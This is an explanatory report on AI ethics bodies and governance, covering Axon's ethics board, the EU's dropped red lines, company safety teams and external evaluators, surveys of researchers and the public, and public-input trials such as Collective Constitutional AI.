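On June 2, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to place armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that would stream live video. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) recounts that chief executive Rick Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers. Axon had promised to consult the board on such plans, but the board had considered only the small trial.

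Nine members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance and had pleaded with the company to pull back before the announcement. They also doubted that the drones had any realistic chance of stopping mass shootings.

Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Axon CEO Rick Smith called it unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, one of the nine, replied that Axon would need a couple of years to develop anything, so it had no reason to rush past its own board. The company later bought a maker of military drones.

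The board's vote did not stop the plan, but the resignations probably helped to. Their effect is hard to judge because the announcement also alarmed many people outside the company. Members can also resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with fewer critics inside.

Axon's board had changed decisions before this. The nine members said their influence had led Axon to keep facial recognition out of all its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. They had reason to think well of their own work, but they also reported that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice, which makes their account more believable. The decision on facial recognition was about whether to build something at all, and a board with no formal power helped bring it about.

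Members also learned what Axon was "thinking about producing in the future", which outsiders rarely find out before a product exists. They thought this knowledge was useful to legislators and campaigners as well as to the company.

### How Europe's red lines disappeared

Governments use ethics bodies too. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed four, among others:

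- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring citizens on their behaviour
- identifying people automatically by their faces
- AI systems that conceal what they are

None of these remained a red line in the final version. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry representatives pressed to have the term removed from the whole document, along with the word "non-negotiable". The experts instead wrote about "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies and three from lobbying associations. Only four were specialists in ethics.

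Metzinger told the European Parliament in March 2019 that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". He called the result "ethics washing", by which he meant that companies encourage ethical debate to delay or prevent laws. In his slides, *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019), he also argued that in some situations no trade-off is ethically acceptable. Haggstrom, who had worked with him on passages that the group dropped, supports his account in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019).

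Academics as well as industry reportedly pressed for deletions. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including AI that becomes independent of people. Klöver and Fanta report that the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group unless the section was removed. The group kept the subject only in a footnote. Floridi was also one of the eight people Google had appointed to its council that spring, so he had been chosen to advise both a government and a company it might regulate.

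In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he wasn't proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. The experts had, for example, asked developers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it, but nobody had to follow the guidelines.

His charge that ethical debate would prevent regulation now looks too pessimistic, at least in Europe. Legislators took up most of the lost red lines in the AI Act:

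| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Banned |
| Automatic identification by face | Ban on real-time use by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI that conceals what it is | Duty to let people know that AI is involved |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act's scope |

The bans took effect in February 2025 (Aronssohn, 2025, *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses*), almost six years after the guidelines came out, so companies did gain time. Metzinger's drafts may have helped the legislators, but the legislators had many other advisers and would probably have heard the public's concern about facial recognition anyway.

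### Teams that a company can close

Companies also employ their own ethics and safety staff, who know more than any outside board but depend on managers for their jobs. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its rules on responsible AI.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then formed the Safety and Security Committee, which at first included many of OpenAI's own directors, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers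 slam company on safety*.

OpenAI continued to employ safety researchers after it closed Leike's superalignment team, and its new committee eventually gained the power to halt releases, which the team never had. But OpenAI had promised the team computing power for a particular kind of research, and a veto over finished models doesn't replace that. Managers could withdraw the promise without asking anyone outside the company.

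In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

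The three dispute this. They told their stories in social media posts and a joint letter of October 8, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes:

- Korbak reported that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
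- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge. Wang describes both a specific reason for the company's suspicion and an innocent explanation, so the account doesn't establish either side's general claim.

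Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking openly to auditors. According to the letter, current employees are already afraid to speak up. The three also urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models closely. That request could affect what OpenAI builds, because the company might have to give up a more capable design if people couldn't follow the model's reasoning.

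### Outside assessors with inside access

One way to address the weakness of internal teams is to bring in people from outside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that independent assessments protect against blind spots. But until recently, the companies tightly controlled what assessors saw and published.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. METR had API access to the model, including a version without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face audit, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the audit's terms and allowed data from only one week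 of the incident.

Both companies loosened their terms that autumn. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI systems.

| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
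|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Access | The model, its reasoning and written answers | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | OpenAI had to approve the report | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

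The Anthropic arrangement covers only METR. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. The OpenAI agreements also partly address the dismissed staff's fear, expressed in their letter, that the company would use their case to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. METR kept its role, but the value of that role will depend on the scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

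Anthropic compared the six METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can mainly publish what it finds. Publishing can still matter, as when METR's review of Anthropic's risk report exposed weaknesses in the company's monitoring. But the assessors examine how well a company understands and controls its models, so even complete access wouldn't give them a say in what those models are for.

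### A review with a complete count

The public mostly hears about ethics bodies when something goes wrong. Suppose 50 companies have advisory boards, and each board objects to two products a year. If managers quietly drop 80 of those 100 products and five boards resign over the others, newspapers will report five failures and no successes. Cases like Google's and Axon's therefore can't show how often ethics bodies succeed, but they can disprove sweeping claims. Axon's choice on facial recognition shows that advisers sometimes change a product, and its drone announcement shows that a clear vote doesn't always protect the public.

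Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review gives a better idea of how often reviewers act, because its organisers counted every proposal in its first year. They designed it to cover a gap in the rules on research ethics. American universities have committees that protect people who take part in studies, but federal rules tell those committees not to consider the long-range effects of applying the research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how their review works:

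1. Researchers who apply for a grant from a Stanford AI institute also write a statement, at least a page long, about their project's risks to society and what they will do about them.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their scientific merits.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each of these proposals and score their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel recommends some projects immediately and sends others back for changes or discussion.
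5. The institute releases the money once the process is complete. It keeps the final decision, even if the panel recommends against a project.

| Type of grant | Proposals | Sent back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Seed | 35 | 10 | 29% |
| Total | 41 | 16 | 39% |

The panel eventually supported all 41. It may have been too lenient, or researchers may have fixed the problems, and the examples suggest some of both. One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and the researchers promised to design the system for use with a teacher in the room. Another team wanted to sense stress at work noninvasively, and acknowledged that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance. The panel asked for specific design features to address this risk. It settled for a promise that the team's papers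 would explain its privacy features and why they matter, though an employer who later bought the technology could ignore them.

Bernstein and colleagues then asked the leaders of the 35 seed projects what had changed, and received replies for 23. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design, as did 67 percent of those whose proposals were sent back. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, though 37 percent of those whose proposals passed the first time would do so only if they had to.

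Interviews with people from 15 projects suggested a smaller effect. Four could name a specific change. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question, with its work on buildings as one application. Six expected the review to influence later decisions, and five thought it had changed nothing in their design. One researcher had already collected the data that concerned the panel.

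These are researchers' own reports, and some of the researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues also didn't measure attitudes beforehand. The best evidence that the review adds something is that, for 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised risks the applicants had missed.

Everyone takes part because funding depends on it. Other funders ask about effects on society, but their questions encourage applicants to describe benefits. The US National Science Foundation, for example, asks about "broader impacts", and *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that its emphasis on benefits gives applicants little reason to mention harm. In a 2024 submission, the organisers of the Stanford review urged the foundation to ask about both benefits and harms.

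By then the reviewers had assessed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that bias came up in 80 percent of projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. These risks go well beyond what most company frameworks cover. Reviewers can usually reduce them by changing the project, but that doesn't settle whether the project is worth doing. A medical researcher complained that the review didn't help "in making those decisions about whether the positives outweigh the negatives".

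### Principles that take AI for granted

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations. It found growing agreement on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. But the organisations differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them.

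All five principles can guide someone who has already decided to build a system. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) made this the centre of their criticism in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, which examined the assumptions and recommendations in well-known statements in favour of ethical AI. The statements tended to treat AI as inevitable and as something experts should manage on everyone's behalf. This left room to debate how to design and use AI but hardly ever whether to build it, and the usual remedy for a harmful system was to build a better one.

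This is a problem of framing in Entman's sense, because how the problem is defined also limits the remedies. A company that promises fair facial recognition accepts a duty to make it work equally well on every face, but it also moves the discussion away from people who don't want facial recognition at all. Counting principles would miss this, since the documents can agree on fairness while all leaving out the same alternative.

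The criticism rests on a close reading of a few statements, and it doesn't fit every ethics body. Axon's board opposed a class of product outright, Metzinger's EU group tried to rule out several, and Google's 2018 principles did rule some out. People do sometimes ask whether to build AI at all, but they have seldom had the authority to enforce their answer. People with more power could undo all three of these attempts. Axon announced its drones despite the board's vote, the EU group deleted its red lines, and Google dropped its list in 2025.

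Supporters of narrow mandates reply that review works only when reviewers have something specific to judge. Stanford HAI found it more productive to examine how a technology would work in a particular setting than to debate the technology itself. A few academics reviewing two documents can decide whether an AI tutor needs a teacher in the room, but they can't settle whether schools should use AI, and few people would accept their right to do so. Membership also matters more when the mandate is broad. Google's employees might have cared less about a think tank president sitting on the company's council if it had only checked products for privacy flaws.

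This is a good defence of reviewing projects one at a time, but someone still has to choose the projects. At Stanford, the institute does this when it decides which research to invite and which proposals have enough merit, before the ethics panel sees any of them. The panel can improve a tutoring system, but nobody asks it whether the same money would do more good in a hospital. A funder could put that question to a similar panel before inviting proposals, when plans are still very easy to change.

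## Surveys of AI researchers and the public: which direction they want

AI researchers and the public have a stronger claim than a handful of academics to a say in which kinds of AI society should have, because researchers build the technology and the public has to live with it. Pollsters have asked both groups how fast AI should develop and who should control it, but have seldom asked which kinds of AI should be built.

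### Four thousand researchers and one open question

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in 92 countries, which a team at University College London conducted in the summer of 2024. The team collected 43,325 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before peer review, and identified 165,226 authors. They emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

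The team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. It analysed 4,260 responses, equal to about 4.3 percent of the people it invited. More than three quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results show little about the staff of companies that build frontier models.

One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes spending a summer reading the replies and sorting them by hand, after an attempt to do it with software had failed. An answer could go into as many as three categories. These are some of them:

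| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| Lack of public involvement | 0.1% |

Existential risk here means the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent figure as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy. Karanam found about the same share in universities and industry.

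The figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It counted worries about alignment and control, very advanced AI (2.0 percent) and people losing their agency (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4 percent of answers, since some may appear in more than one category. That is about as much as malicious use alone. But combining malicious use with misuse, overuse and uncritical use gives nearly a quarter of answers, so the largest group of worries still concerns what people do with AI after its release.

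### Why a request for probabilities gives a different answer

A survey from the previous autumn seems to contradict UCL's. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They paid respondents, and 15 percent of those they contacted took part. They asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the question. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more.

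Both results can be true of the same people. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity and are certain that it will spread misinformation. If asked for their single greatest worry, all 100 might name misinformation, because it is already happening. In that case, no answer would mention extinction, even though all 100 would give it a 10 percent chance if asked for a probability.

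An open question records only the worries that come to mind first. A question that asks for the probability of extinction makes people choose a number, even if they have hardly thought about it. Only about 10 percent of the respondents to Grace's survey said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than people. UCL's 3 percent therefore doesn't measure how many researchers consider extinction possible, and the higher figures don't measure how many are preoccupied with it.

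Small changes to a forecasting question can also change the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answers implied a date 17 years away when they asked for the year by which this had a 50 percent chance of happening, but 34 years away when they named years and asked for the probability.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that such surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran this one. Grace and colleagues concede that experts in AI aren't experts in forecasting. They looked for signs that people with strong views had been more likely to take part, and found none large enough to change the results much. The two surveys agree more closely when their questions are more similar. When Grace and colleagues listed 11 possible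 harms, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other harm.

### What researchers think about pace and control

A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction from advanced AI may still want to build it because of the other 90 percent. Survey questions about how fast AI should be developed come closer to measuring the direction researchers want than questions about extinction risk do.

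Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 39 percent faster progress. Only 5 percent chose "much slower". UCL asked researchers whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten said no and 29 percent said yes, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*.

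The first result leans slightly towards speed and the second towards caution, but someone happy with the current pace could also reject "as quickly as possible". Grace and colleagues also told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear of falling behind a rival.

Fifty-one percent of UCL's respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed, and the rest did neither. The survey didn't define AGI, so people may have had different systems in mind. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent). The survey can't show whether the belief leads people to favour speed or the other way round. But a researcher who is sure that someone will build AGI has little reason to ask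 whether it should be built, and the leading companies reason in much the same way.

Most respondents to the UCL survey thought industry had too much influence over AI research priorities. When asked how governments should change their funding, researchers favored health care and education much more than military AI. This is one of the few survey questions about what to build, and the researchers' preferences differ sharply from the priorities in the public research budgets that Stirling and colleagues described.

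The researchers wanted AI to take a different direction, but they didn't want to share that choice widely. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, found that they wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", with a say in how society uses AI but not in what researchers develop. It also found that researchers tended to think of the public as lacking knowledge. Only 0.1 percent of the answers to the open question, or about four people, named a lack of public involvement as the main worry.

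### Whom researchers trust

The most detailed figures on researchers' trust in institutions still come from autumn 2019, when Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 authors from two leading conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and received 524 replies. Respondents rated from 0 to 3 how much they would trust an organisation to act in the public's best interests if it could strongly shape advanced AI.

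Scientific associations and international research organisations such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, scored above 2 for trust. The EU scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than most other companies, and Facebook scored lowest among American companies. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56 in a similar survey from 2018. Zhang and colleagues noted that the organisations researchers trusted most had a fairly small role in developing or managing AI.

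That is still the case, but the trust scores may be out of date. Since the survey, OpenAI has dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, and Google has dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. Newer surveys of experts are more about power than trust. When the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts in 2026, almost 70 percent expected frontier AI laboratories to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. One of their main concerns was that the laboratories would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

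All the large surveys of researchers predate the advances of 2026. Grace's respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, and AI has since solved many such problems. Researchers may now be more worried or more enthusiastic as a result.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. If researchers were evenly split between speeding up AI development and slowing it down, but those who wanted it slower were twice as likely to reply, two thirds of the answers would favour slowing down. Zhang and colleagues found that people who replied to their survey were more likely to work in universities than those who didn't, which could affect the results on questions about trust in companies.

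### What the public says about pace

Americans are much less divided than researchers over the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, which recruits its panel by random sampling. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) chose "too fast".

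People who say AI is moving too fast haven't necessarily said what they want the government to do, or what they would give up for a slower pace. Gallup asked about this tradeoff in a 2025 poll. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Most people therefore still favour caution when a pollster mentions the tradeoff, although anyone who already thinks AI is moving too fast would find a slower pace easy to accept.

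Attitudes toward AI vary outside the United States. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, writing in *AI*, found in a June 2026 poll of 2,055 UK adults that attitudes had become more negative over three years. Most people thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to, so their buying decisions can't show whether they accept it. But in a 30-country survey reported by Stanford HAI, 59 percent of respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and people in Southeast Asia were among the most optimistic.

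### Whether to build superintelligence

Support for holding back the most powerful systems is also high, at least in the abstract. The Future of Life Institute (2025) campaigns against building superintelligence and organised a public statement on it in October 2025. It polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and 5 percent supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. A majority still expected someone to build superhuman AI.

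A few months earlier, the polling firm Verasight had told 1,509 adults that "some experts" proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks, to last until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent were in favour, 16 percent were against and 17 percent were unsure. Crediting the idea to experts and mentioning no drawback probably raised support.

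The alternative respondents are offered can affect their answers even more. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters who had to choose between pairs of policies. One of the policies was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research shows they are safe.

| Choice | Support for the ban | Support for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
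| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

The answers in the two rows are consistent, because a voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first row and reject it in the second. But someone could publish only the first row and say that voters want to stop AI, or only the second and say that they reject a ban by three to one.

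These figures are less reliable than AP-NORC's because the institute used online panels that anyone can join. It also described the standards as preventing AI from escaping human control or helping to make biological weapons, goals few people would oppose. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

Fewer people object to AI altogether. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 percent of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI whatever its benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

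### Who should decide

Most Americans don't trust AI companies or the federal government to make decisions about AI, but they agree less on whom they do trust. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) paid for a YouGov survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 percent each for the federal government and international bodies and 43 percent for independent experts. Anthropic had little reason to invent a result that reflects badly on its own industry, but it did choose the questions.

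Seventy-one percent nonetheless wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 68 percent of Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, though, 39 percent said they trusted neither party to handle AI well. Fox News said registered voters in its own poll wanted to go slow on AI but didn't know who should steer. Stanford HAI reports that 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81 percent of people in Singapore. The American share was the lowest of any country in the survey.

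Independent experts have no agreed way to act for the public. UCL's respondents, most of them academics, disagreed with each other about the pace of AI development and AGI. They were also far more optimistic than the British public. Nine percent of them thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public in a 2023 survey.

### How these wishes compare with what institutions pursue

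The widest gap is between the American public and its government's strategy. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. About half considered it that important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer to compete with China. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because of the race with China. Likely voters preferred mandatory to voluntary government review of the most capable models by 65 percent to 22, but the order he signed that June made review voluntary.

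Some company leaders are closer to the public than the president is on how fast AI should develop. Ortutay and Sanders report that the heads of frontier developers have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was a small step in that direction. The European Union's binding rules are also closer than the White House accord to what most Americans say they want, though the EU has since delayed many of those rules.

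Few pollsters ask what people would like AI to do, so these preferences are harder to compare. Anthropic let respondents choose three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Forty-eight percent picked curing diseases and 36 percent picked helping people with disabilities, while therapy and relief from loneliness came near the bottom. For most of the work tasks Anthropic listed, a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs. Developers are nevertheless putting much of their effort into agents for office work, and companion chatbots have a large market. The American government's Genesis Mission, which focuses on scientific discovery, matches the public's hopes better.

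If developers use the same general-purpose models for medicine and office work, people may not get one without the other. Their wishes may also conflict over pace, since many who want AI to develop more slowly also hope it will cure cancer. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 27 percent of respondents put slowing development among their top three choices, compared with 47 percent for making companies legally liable for harm.

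Poll respondents have a few seconds for each question and no chance to hear opposing arguments, unlike members of the public who spend days deliberating on rules for AI. None of these pollsters asked whether respondents would wait longer for a cure in return for slower AI development, or whether they would prefer specialised medical tools to a general model that could also take their jobs.

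## Trials in which the public helped set rules for AI

Since 2023, a few developers have run trials in which members of the public propose or judge rules for a chatbot. The developer then tries to build the results into a model or its own rulebook. Anthropic announced the best documented of these trials in *Collective Constitutional AI*, which says that a small number of developers mostly set the values of AI models and that the public has little opportunity to weigh in.

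### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic ran its trial in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways for the public to influence AI. The two organisations used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. The model produces two responses to the same request, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle. Further training makes the model more likely to give responses like the ones picked. The principles are in ordinary language, so people who can't program can write them.

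Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, using a platform called Polis. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Anyone who had cast 30 votes could add more.
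3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't carry out. This cut 1,127 statements to 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers kept the statements that had strong support in both.
5. They merged overlapping statements and rewrote them as 75 instructions to the model.

Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so a typical participant voted on only a small part of the list.

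To measure support across groups, the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

C = P(A) × P(B)

A statement's score is the estimated probability that a random member of group A agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for group B. The statement needed a score of at least about 0.723 to pass. If 95 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B agree, the score is 0.57 and the statement fails, even though about 83 percent of all participants support it. Overall support is that high because group A is nearly twice as large as group B. If both groups agree at the same rate, the statement needs slightly more than 85 percent support in each.

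The researchers chose the cut-off only to give the public's constitution 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, which made the two easier to compare.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, because principles chosen by most participants also govern those who disagreed. The multiplication makes it harder for a large group to outvote a small one, but it also leaves out statements the groups disagree on. One such statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed, so the constitution doesn't settle which should come first. A process that keeps only what nearly everyone accepts leaves the most political choices to the developer or the model.

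### One rule from vote to product

Participants' statements on disability show how the process worked. One was that AI should be "adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities". A second called only for accessibility, and a third for understanding. All three had enough support in both groups, and the researchers combined them into principle 14, which tells the model to choose the response that best meets all these aims.

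Suppose a blind user asks how to fill in an online form. One response says to click the green button on the right, and the other names each field and button in order. Principle 14 favours the second response, and training on many such choices makes the model more likely to write that way.

A principle on disability rights from this trial had no close equivalent in Anthropic's own constitution. The company later added it to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models, which it released in March 2024. Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to adopt.

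### How the two models compared

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the public's 75 principles beside the company's 58. About half the concepts overlap. The public emphasized objectivity and accessibility more than the company did, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

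| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings use the Elo system, best known from chess. A gap of 22 points is small, with raters expected to prefer the higher-scoring model in about 53 of 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant. They label the measure harmlessness in the text but harmfulness in the results table, which would reverse the gap's meaning.

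The model trained on the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories of a bias test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. It also stated facts more readily. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it answered no and explained why, while the other model declined to give a view.

On questions from opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's rules was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political views, across the range from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model refused to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which need not share their opinions.

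Because only the constitutions differed, this is good evidence that the choice of principles affects a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution.

The experiment also can't show that public participation itself improved the model. If an Anthropic employee had written the same 75 principles alone, the training would have produced the same result. Participation still matters because people affected by a model may have a right to help choose its rules, but a bias score can't measure whether they had that power.

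Participants read in their instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". In practice, they influenced an experimental model and, later, one principle in a product. Huang and colleagues admit that their method doesn't cover a company's organisational or governance decisions and could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

### OpenAI pays for democratic experiments

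In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of writing rules for AI. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people. Teams could choose from a list of questions or add their own, but the programme covered only how models behave. OpenAI said it set this limit because it could change a model as recommended and test it against the original. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also consider AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits.

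OpenAI said it didn't intend the results to be binding, at least at first. It also warned applicants about "participation washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part without giving them real influence.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what the program's ten winning teams learned. A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose them from nearly 1,000 applicants. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines that each had over 72 percent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. But every session also included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

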